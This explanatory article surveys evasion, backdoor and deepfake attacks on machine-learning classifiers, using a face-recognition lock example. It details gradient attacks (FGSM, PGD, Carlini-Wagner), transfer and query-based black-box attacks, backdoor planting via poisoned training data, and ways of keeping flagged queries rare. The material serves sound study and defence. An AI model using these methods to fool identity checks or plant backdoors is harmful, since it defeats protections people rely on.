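# Evasion, backdoor and deepfake attacks on AI systems

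## The three attacks and how they differ

Evasion attacks, backdoor attacks and deepfakes are ways to make a machine-learning system, or a person, accept something false. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. A backdoor attack happens earlier, during training, and plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger (a pattern, phrase or object chosen by the attacker) is present. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that a neural network has made or altered to show a person doing or saying something they did not.

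Evasion and backdoor attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on the statistical, data-driven side of AI systems rather than problems such as stolen passwords or faulty code. Deepfakes fall only partly within this field, and people disagree about how much. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the terms below follow that report.

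### How a classifier works

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories: an email into spam or not spam, a photograph into one of several people. Take a front door whose lock has a small camera, and suppose that a classifier decides whether the face outside belongs to Anna, who owns the house, to her lodger Ben, or to a stranger. (Commercial face locks usually compare a new face with a stored one instead of choosing from a fixed list, but the simpler design is enough to show all three attacks.)

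The classifier receives the camera image as a list of numbers giving each pixel's brightness in each colour. It runs these through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, and produces three scores that add up to one, such as 0.92 for Anna, 0.05 for Ben and 0.03 for a stranger. If Anna or Ben scores above a threshold, the door opens. The numbers the classifier multiplies by are called weights. A neural network, the kind of classifier used in modern face recognition, can have millions of weights, which people do not set by hand.

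Training sets the classifier's weights. The manufacturer collects photographs, labels each one with the correct name, starts from random weights and scores the classifier's answers with a loss function, which measures how wrong they are. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For a photograph of Anna, the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gives her name a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives her name 0.1.

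Now pick a single weight and ask what would happen to the loss if that weight rose very slightly. Suppose a rise of 0.001 makes the loss fall by 0.002; the slope for that weight is then −2. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the weights, and a method from calculus gives the whole list in one pass. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

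where η is the size of the step, and then repeats this with more photographs, many thousands of times.

Once the loss stops falling, the manufacturer tests the classifier on photographs kept out of training, freezes the weights and ships the lock. NIST calls the period when the lock is in use the deployment stage. During this stage, the lock classifies images without changing its weights.

The weights hold whatever regularities in the photographs happened to lower the loss, including some that no person would use to recognise Anna. The same calculus that gives a slope for each weight also gives one for each pixel, which shows how much the loss would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Training uses the weights' slopes to lower the loss, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can use the pixels' slopes to raise it.

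### One lock, three attacks

A burglar comes to Anna's door in glasses with a strange pattern printed on the frames. He designed the pattern in advance so that his face with the glasses on would score above the lock's threshold for "Anna". The lock itself is unchanged, and without the glasses it would not open for him. This is evasion, and the camera's picture of him is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to cause a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which researchers printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition systems either miss the wearer or mistake him for somebody else.

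Many laboratory versions skip the glasses and change the image file directly, by amounts too small for people to notice. The changes must stay within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which might let each pixel change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. With glasses, the burglar can make the frames as conspicuous as he likes, but he can change only the part of the picture that they cover.

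In the backdoor version, the burglar acts months earlier, adding pictures to the collection the manufacturer uses to train the lock. They show various people in black-framed glasses, all labelled "Anna". During training, the easiest way to lower the loss on those pictures is to connect the frames with her name, so the finished weights contain a rule that nobody at the company intended. The lock still recognises Anna without glasses, lets Ben in and keeps strangers out. The company's final test finds no problem because the trigger does not appear in the test photographs. The burglar can then get in by wearing black frames, as could anyone else. The example comes from *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), in which a face-recognition system takes any wearer of black frames for its administrator. A careful attacker would choose rarer frames,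 because black ones are common and the lock would soon start opening for neighbours.

Both attacks can use a pair of glasses, so they are easy to confuse. The printed frames exploit a weakness the model already had, so the burglar has to compute a pattern that suits that model and usually his own face as well. With the black frames, he planted the weakness himself, so he can choose any object as the trigger and lend it to a friend. A universal adversarial patch falls between the two. It is a computed pattern that fools a clean model on many different inputs, and Gao and colleagues compare it to a "ghost" backdoor. They add that planted triggers usually succeed more often than such patches, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and that backdoors hold up better than adversarial examples when viewpoint and lighting change.

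For the deepfake, the burglar needs recordings of Anna, perhaps from her holiday videos, but no glasses or access to the factory. A neural network turns the recordings into a clip of her blinking and turning her head, which he shows to the camera on a screen. Showing a false face to a real camera is a presentation attack. If the identity check runs over the internet, he might instead replace the camera's output with his clip, which is an injection attack. Either way, the classifier outputs "Anna", which is in a sense correct, because the clip does look like her. The mistake is to assume that a picture of Anna means she is standing there. Some systems test that assumption separately with a liveness check.

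He could also leave the lock alone, call Ben, and play him a synthetic copy of Anna's voice asking him to let the plumber in. This attack doesn't involve a classifier.

### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on predictive systems, which classify or forecast, into three types by goal. Availability attacks stop other people from using the system, for example by spoiling so much of the training data that the lock refuses everyone. Integrity attacks make the system give the answer the attacker wants, for example so that the lock opens for a burglar. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or the data behind it. Smith and Ingram (2025) report in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures of individuals from a face-recognition model. Evasion and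 backdoor attacks are mostly integrity attacks.

Integrity attacks also differ in whether the attacker needs a specific wrong output. A burglar at Anna's door needs a targeted attack, because the system must identify the burglar as "Anna" or "Ben". Someone who wants to walk past a camera that looks for known shoplifters can use an untargeted attack, because any wrong name works.

Attackers differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, or nothing at all. Cases in between are called gray-box, e.g. an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues defend the white-box case as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet, though they grant that it rests on very strong assumptions, and it may look far-fetched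 for a door lock. Attackers may also know about the defences, and an attack designed with a particular defence in mind is called an adaptive attack. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, are more sceptical. They point out that most published attacks depend on computing gradients, which may not be how anyone attacks a system in practice. An intruder who already has access to the computers may find it easier to tamper with the model file.

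Access is what the attacker can touch, and Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- control of the testing data, which here means whatever appears before the lock's camera;
- control of some of the training data;
- control of the model, including its weights;
- control of the source code that trains it;
- query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the answers;
- "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can contribute photographs, and somebody else decides what name goes on them.

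Query access varies widely. An attacker can learn very little from a lock that shuts down after a few refusals, but much more from an online service that returns a score for every picture.

An evasion attacker needs control of the testing data and, depending on the method, query access to the model or knowledge of its weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and later include it in an input. Controlling the training data is the standard way to plant a backdoor, but Gao and colleagues count six ways, including through a poisoned software library, an outside contractor who does the training, and a ready-made model that the attacker has tampered with and put up for download.

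If the lock identifies 980 out of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 98%. If somebody then attacks every photograph within a stated budget and the lock still gets 400 right, its robust accuracy is 40%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. If any error will do and the attacker starts only from the 980 photographs the lock got right, that rate is 580 out of 980, or about 59%. For a backdoor, the attacker wants a high attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and a clean accuracy that stays near 98%, since a visible drop would prompt somebody at the factory to investigate.

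| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must control | Who or what it deceives | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | The input at that moment; some methods also need the weights or many answers from the model | The model | Attack success rate or robust accuracy, within a stated budget |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Some of the training data, the code or the model; later, an input with the trigger | The model, and the people who tested and approved it | Attack success rate on inputs with the trigger, alongside clean accuracy |
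| Deepfake, machine as judge | Use | Recordings of the person to imitate; what the camera, microphone or data feed delivers | The identity check | Share of false attempts that the check accepts |
| Deepfake, person as judge | None (no model is under attack) | Recordings of the person to imitate; a way to reach the victim | The viewer or listener | Share of people who take it for real; in a crime, what the victim handed over |

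### Are deepfakes attacks on AI?

The table splits deepfakes into two rows, which reflects one side of a debate. On this view, a deepfake attacks an AI system when a machine judges it, and is a misuse of AI when a person does. The distinction matters because it affects who should fix the problem. For the clip at the door, that is the maker of the lock. For the phone call, it is more likely to be Ben, or someone who can persuade him to call Anna back.

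NIST's report agrees with the first half. In its section on real-world evasion, Vassilev and colleagues include attempts to fool ID.me, a service that US state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming benefits. The company found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed images or videos of others. The figure combines these methods, so it doesn't show how common deepfakes were.

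This placement is open to reasonable objections, some based on the report's own definitions. Its glossary describes an adversarial example as a modified sample that leads a model to misclassify. The clip of Anna need not modify any particular sample, and the face classifier that outputs "Anna" has arguably classified it correctly. A good colour print might fool the system in the same way with no AI involved. If the burglar feeds his clip in behind the camera, the weak point is the software around the model. That looks like a traditional cybersecurity problem, which NIST leaves to other taxonomies.

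The argument for counting a deepfake that fools a face or voice check as evasion is that the system has to be judged as a whole. Its liveness check is often a trained classifier too, and the fake makes that classifier give a wrong answer at the time of use, which fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation well enough. For face and voice checks, this argument seems stronger than the objection to it. The drawback is that "evasion" then covers both a carefully computed pixel pattern and a rubber mask, and a defence against one may not work against the other.

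The call to Ben is harder to classify. For generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal called misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions that an owner has put on a system. If the burglar tricks a commercial voice service into copying Anna's voice against its rules, the trick counts as misuse enablement, but the fraud that follows does not. If his software had no restrictions, nothing in the episode counts. The glossary has no entry for "deepfake".

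Deepfakes fit more naturally into another NIST document, the preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which was open for comment until January 30, 2026. Its three overlapping areas are securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting cyberattacks that use AI. The call to Ben would fall under thwarting, and the clip at the lock would fall under both securing and thwarting. The rule about who judges the fake also has borderline cases, since some identity checks let software screen a video and then leave the decision to a human reviewer.

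### From spam filters to deep networks

The field is older than the deep networks that made it famous. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to a theoretical paper of 1988, but practical work began with email. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past simple filters with small changes to a message, such as adding words that the filter associated with honest mail. Researchers then attacked the training of worm detectors (2006) and spam filters (2008). In 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and one by Biggio, independently used gradients to construct adversarial examples, with Szegedy's group targeting deep networks that classified images. Gu and colleagues published the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, in 2017. Research has grown so much since 2014 that many papers date the field from that year, which Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni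 and colleagues (2026) call a misconception in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They also point to early work in biometrics, where Matsumoto and colleagues got fingerprint readers to accept fake fingers.

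## Changing an input when the attacker can see inside the model

A white-box evasion attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the pixels' slopes to raise the loss. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and δ for the change, a list with one number for each pixel in each colour. The attacker's problem is then

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

and x + δ must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem this way and showed that earlier attacks were different attempts at solving it.

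As written, the attack is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t (for the burglar, "Anna") and minimises L(x + δ, t) instead.

The condition |δᵢ| ≤ ε limits the largest change to any single value, called the max norm or L∞. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use L2, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, and L0, the number of pixels that differ. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255. The L∞ distance is then about 0.031, the L2 distance is about 1.74, and the L0 distance is 1,024, since every pixel changes.

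All three norms approximate whether people would notice a change, and Carlini and Wagner accept that none does so perfectly. A budget can also be too large for a useful test. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on images whose values run from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so the 70% figure only shows that the test used a weak attack.

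### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of the image, but close to x a straight-line approximation may be good enough:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for the i-th value. The attacker can't change L(x, y), so he only has to make the rest of the sum large, and he can do that one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best δᵢ is +ε. If it is negative, the best is −ε. The whole attack is therefore

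δ = ε · sign(g),

which raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The attacker moves a value with a tiny slope just as far as one with a steep slope, because under the max norm the extra movement costs him nothing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. It needs the gradient only once.

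A linear model shows where the power comes from. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "Anna" if the total is positive and "not Anna" if it is negative. Every weight has size 0.02, some of them positive and some negative. A clean photograph of Anna scores +1.2, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. (Assume that no input is so close to 0 or 1 that it can't move.) Each change takes 0.0314 × 0.02, about 0.00063, off the score, which is next to nothing. But there are 3,072 of them, and they all push the same way:

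3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

The score drops from +1.2 to about −0.73, and the output flips to "not Anna".

If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each input to decide whether to move it up or down by the same 8/255, most of the changes cancel. The sum of n random steps of size a has an average of zero and a standard deviation of a√n, here 0.00063 × √3,072, or about 0.035. Flipping the answer would take a sum more than 34 standard deviations from the average. Every value is off by exactly 8 levels out of 255 in both pictures, but the computed change moves the score 55 times as far as a typical random one.

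For a deep network the straight line is only an approximation, so Goodfellow and colleagues tested how well the attack works on one. On MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25. The network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits easily after a change of this size, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 87.15%. For one photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, a change equivalent to one step on the 0-to-255 scale was enough to make a well-known network mislabel it.

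### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The slopes the attacker computed at x may be wrong by the time he has moved the whole distance ε. So he can take a smaller step α, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) ).

Π is a projection, which puts the image back inside the budget if a step has taken it outside. For the max norm, this means clipping each pixel value to the allowed range. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth would make it 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the slope has changed sign by then, the next step takes it down to 106. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker is increasing the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative. Kurakin and colleagues had already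 published a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, and Mądry and colleagues added random starting points inside the budget.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the budget and the attack climbs whichever one it starts near. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks were far apart, in directions almost at right angles to each other, but nearly all the same height, with no outliers. From this they conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they grant that a few much higher peaks could exist. The conjecture seems reasonable for the networks they tried, but the evidence comes from two sets of small images, and the conjecture covers only attackers who rely on gradients.

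Repeating the step matters most against a network that somebody has trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 by feeding it attacked images (adversarial training, which belongs with the defences). With ε = 8/255, its accuracy was:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

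Testing the network with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 became the standard benchmark after this work.

### The smallest change that works: Carlini and Wagner

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner fix the damage and look for the smallest change:

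minimise D(x, x + δ), with C(x + δ) = t,

where D is one of the three distances and C is the label that the model outputs. An optimiser can't work with the condition directly. A label either changes or it doesn't, so there is no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that falls to zero exactly when the model outputs t. The version they settled on uses the logits, the raw scores that a network produces just before its last step turns them into probabilities:

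f(x′) = max( highest raw score of any other label − raw score of t, 0 ).

Say the burglar's photograph has raw scores of 7 for a stranger, 3 for Anna and 1 for Ben. With Anna as the target, f is 4. It shrinks as he alters the picture and reaches zero when Anna's score catches up with the stranger's. The attack then minimises both things at once,

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ),

where c sets how much a wrong label is worth compared with a small change. If c is too low, the cheapest solution is to leave the picture alone. If c is too high, the search rushes to change the label and pays little attention to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works, by trying a value and then moving up or down. Replacing the 0 in f with a negative number makes the search go on until the target label is ahead by a chosen margin.

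Using the raw scores was important. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the ordinary training loss, which most earlier papers had suggested, did worst. When a network is very confident, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. The average slope of the training loss was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times steeper. Any c high enough to get the search moving is therefore far too high once the search nears the adversarial example.

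The method is slow. In this comparison, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search for c with 10,000 gradient steps in each, while the fast gradient sign method took a single step. But the slower method can succeed with tiny changes. On ImageNet, in what they call an extreme example, they made a network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which turns a 100 into a 101, for instance.

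Their results also depend heavily on the target label. For MNIST digits, the average L2 change needed was 1.94 for the easiest wrong label, 3.47 for one picked at random and 6.03 for the hardest. An untargeted attack in effect takes the easiest label every time, so the same model can look about three times as fragile in one paper as in another if the reader doesn't check which kind of attack the researchers used. DeepFool, another smallest-change method, is untargeted by design. It treats the network as linear, computes the shortest route to another label and takes a step that way, then repeats the process because the network isn't really linear.

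In the linear example, the smallest change can be calculated without a search. The absolute values of the weights add up to 61.44, so a shift of 1.2 / 61.44 ≈ 0.0195 in every input brings the score to zero. That is just under 5/255, well within the 8/255 budget.

### Two papers from 2013

Early versions of both ways of writing the problem appeared in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper that first appeared in 2013, used gradients to attack several common kinds of classifier and tested the method on PDF malware detectors. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attack pushes the detector's score as far towards "harmless" as it can, so that the model is confidently wrong. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this paper with the first optimisation-based evasion of a learning algorithm, and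 notes that PDFs suit such attacks because their structure allows many fine changes.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, describes a search for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that would make a model give an image a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were too small to see. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" of the space of possible images that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. A common analogy is with the rational numbers, which lie close to every real number although a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational.

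As the pockets idea predicts, random sampling misses the misclassified inputs in the worked example, but those inputs don't lie in pockets. Every input on the far side of a flat boundary gets the wrong label, and random changes miss that region because they go in unhelpful directions. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the pockets idea also leaves open the main question of why a classifier would behave this way.

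### Near-linearity in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the effect in the worked example explains why deep networks are vulnerable. In their general version, changing each of n inputs by ε shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The change in the score therefore grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. On this view, the same near-linearity makes them easy to attack.

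"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives evidence beyond the success of its one-step attack that models are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. A purely linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s got 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of attacked ones wrong, so depth isn't necessary for the vulnerability. When an image was moved steadily along the attack direction, a network's raw scores followed straight segments and the wrong labels held over wide ranges of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The paper also tested a radial basis function network, a very non-linear model whose confidence fades as an input moves away from its stored examples. It still got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%. Deeper networks of this kind were hard to train.

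One weakness is that the clean score is also a sum over n inputs, so it may grow with n as well. In the worked example, suppose half the weights are positive. An image that is white wherever the weight is positive and black elsewhere would score about 30, and an attack that shifts the score by 1.93 wouldn't reverse its sign. The photograph of Anna is vulnerable because its score of 1.2 is small next to 61.44, the sum of the weight sizes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the exact condition. Changing each input by 2|score| / (sum of weight sizes) reverses the sign of the score and keeps its size, so a small change suffices when that ratio is small. The ratio is very likely to be small if the weights point in a random direction. Trained weights don't, so something about the data or the training must keep ordinary images this close to the boundary.

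Experiments also count against the linear explanation. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that there is significantly more non-linearity in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

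That conclusion is probably too strong, because a network can be nearly linear without being exactly linear. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, then measured the target label's raw score along the line from each image to its adversarial example. The score's correlation with a straight line was above 0.9. The score can stay close to a straight line across many region borders if it bends only a little at each. Near-linearity doesn't explain every attack, though. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which would be impossible in a linear model.

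### Features that people do not use

The linear argument takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training would spread weight over thousands of faint details. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training does this because those details predict the label.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

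A made-up case with two measurements per image shows the difference. The first measurement averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow a bell curve, the first alone classifies 84% of images correctly and the second alone 98%. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2, those figures drop to 79% and 2%. Ordinary training lowers the loss using whatever predicts the label, so it relies heavily on the second measurement, and removing that measurement would reduce accuracy on clean images. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general result for two bell-shaped clouds of data, where the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the measure of distance that matters for telling the clouds apart and the one that limits the attacker.

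Their main experiment tests whether real images contain such features. They took each training photograph, such as one of a dog, chose another label, such as "cat", and used a small targeted attack to make an ordinary network output that label. They saved the altered picture, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on untouched photographs with their true labels. Although the training set looks mislabelled to a person, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

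The researchers then made the test harder by always giving the same wrong label to the same class, so that every dog was labelled "cat", instead of choosing the wrong labels at random. Anything a network learned from the visible shape of a dog would now lead it to wrong answers. It still got 43.7% right, so the useful information must have come from the tiny changes.

In the reverse experiment, they built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features that an attack-resistant network used. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way had good accuracy on clean images and considerable resistance to attack. When they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network, the resulting network had almost no resistance. This is evidence that the weakness lies partly in the data. It also suggests why an attack on one model often works on another, since both may have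 learned the same faint features.

How much this explains is still in dispute. Gabriel Goh showed that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version can come from robust features that leak through the attack. This objection doesn't seem to apply to the fixed-label version, where any leak would lower accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran raised a stronger objection by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful, which shows that at least some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a model vulnerable.

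Researchers also disagree about how alien these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which criticises the theory, describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans, unlike the edges and colour combinations of robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates two cases. Some non-robust features are accidents of the data set with no connection to anything a person would recognise. Others respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with robust features, so a change that looks like noise may still be tied to something recognisable. People may also notice some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, recounts an experiment in which volunteers saw adversarial images and had to choose the label that a computer would give. For most of the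 images, they chose the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

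## Evasion by transfer, by queries, by physical objects and by text

The gradient methods in the last section require the model's weights, which the burglar at Anna's door does not have. He can compute his change on a different model and hope it also works on the lock, or he can work out the change from the lock's responses.

### Building the attack on a substitute

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input computed to fool one model also fools another. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists transfer between networks of different designs, between different learning methods, and between models that do different jobs, such as finding objects in a picture and tracing their outlines.

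To use transfer, the attacker collects pictures like those the target handles and either labels them himself or sends them to the target and records its answers. He trains a substitute model on these labeled pictures, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits the result to the target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, some researchers skip the queries and attack several substitutes together. A change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network.

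The linear classifier from the last section gives a feel for how alike the two models have to be. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share q of the 3,072 inputs. Where the signs agree, the attacker's change pushes the target's score the way he wants, and where they disagree it pushes back. The total shift is

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 × (2q − 1) ≈ 1.93 × (2q − 1).

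When the models are unrelated, q is about 0.5 and the pushes cancel. To bring a score of +1.2 down to zero, the attacker needs a q of at least 0.81. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowers this threshold to 0.66, so a larger change can make up for a poorer substitute.

Two separately trained models might agree this well because they have learned the same faint features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied the geometry instead in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They estimated that the adversarial directions around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of this space. The models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the output label changes, were also close together in every kind of direction, including harmless ones. Transfer isn't guaranteed, however, as the same researchers constructed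 cases in which it fails.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity as the two main factors in transfer. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that examples may transfer easily from model A to model B but not from B to A, and that a jagged loss surface makes them transfer less well. To improve transfer, it proposes averaging the gradient over points near the image, which smooths out details peculiar to the substitute.

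Targeted attacks transfer much worse than untargeted ones. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes experiments in which examples still fooled the second model, but not into giving the label that the attacker had chosen. A specific label such as "Anna" is harder to produce than just any wrong label, so transfer is less useful to a burglar who needs that label.

### Estimating slopes from scores

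If the target returns its scores, the attacker can measure slopes without seeing the weights. He raises one pixel value slightly, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h,

where h is the size of the nudge and eᵢ means that only the i-th value moves. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one gradient of a 32 × 32 colour image. An attack of 20 steps would need more than 120,000.

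It is cheaper to nudge all the values at once in a random direction u and see how much the loss changes. The attacker repeats this with n directions and averages:

g ≈ (1/n) · Σ [ ( L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ) / 2σ ] · u,

where σ is the size of the nudge. Directions that raise the loss count for more, so the average points roughly uphill. With 50 directions, an estimate costs 100 queries. It is a poor estimate, but the attacker takes many steps and the errors partly cancel. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes an estimator of this family as widely used.

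Other attacks try random changes instead of estimating a gradient. They query the model after each change and keep the change only if it reduces the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the margin falls below zero within the allowed number of queries. One such method, Square Attack, tries square blocks of noise. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), it often succeeds with a few dozen queries.

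### Walking along the boundary

A real lock would probably just open or stay shut, which gives the attacker only a label and no slope to measure. The Boundary Attack works around this problem by starting from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants.

Suppose for now that the burglar can submit image files to the lock. He has a photograph of Anna, which the lock accepts, and one of himself, which it refuses. The lock's answer changes somewhere on the straight line between the two pictures. He tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and keeps halving. Ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. From there he takes small random steps, discards any that the lock refuses, and moves closer to his own photograph whenever the lock still accepts the result. After enough steps he has a picture that looks like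 him and that the lock identifies as Anna.

A later method, HopSkipJump, needs fewer queries. At the boundary, the attacker tries many tiny random changes to the input and notes which ones the lock accepts. Adding up the accepted changes and subtracting the refused ones gives an estimate of the direction straight across the boundary.

### How many queries an attacker gets

*Random Logit Scaling* reports that black-box attacks need dozens of queries when the attacker sees the model's scores and thousands when the attacker sees only its labels. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. These figures are hard to compare because the number of queries depends on the perturbation budget, the image size and whether the attack is targeted.

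Attackers have to consider which queries may draw attention, as well as how many they make. If a service screens for banned pictures, it may record every query that it still recognises as banned. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) discusses an attack designed to keep such queries rare. The attack makes about 10 million queries for every 1,000 recognised as banned, which would cost $10,000 at a tenth of a cent per query.

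Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all, and the query budgets common in research were larger than most of these systems would allow. The respondents were recruited through social media, professional contacts and online AI communities, so they may not represent the industry. Because some attacks need few queries, Grosse and colleagues don't dismiss the threat.

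### Attacks on physical objects

An attacker in the street can change an object but can't directly change the pixels a camera records. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list four difficulties for such attacks. Distance, angle and light vary, and the attacker can't alter the background. A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record, and printers don't reproduce colours exactly.

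*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) deals with the changing view through a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the target's probability for one picture, the attacker maximises its average logarithm over many views:

maximise the average over t of ln p(target | t(x + δ)),

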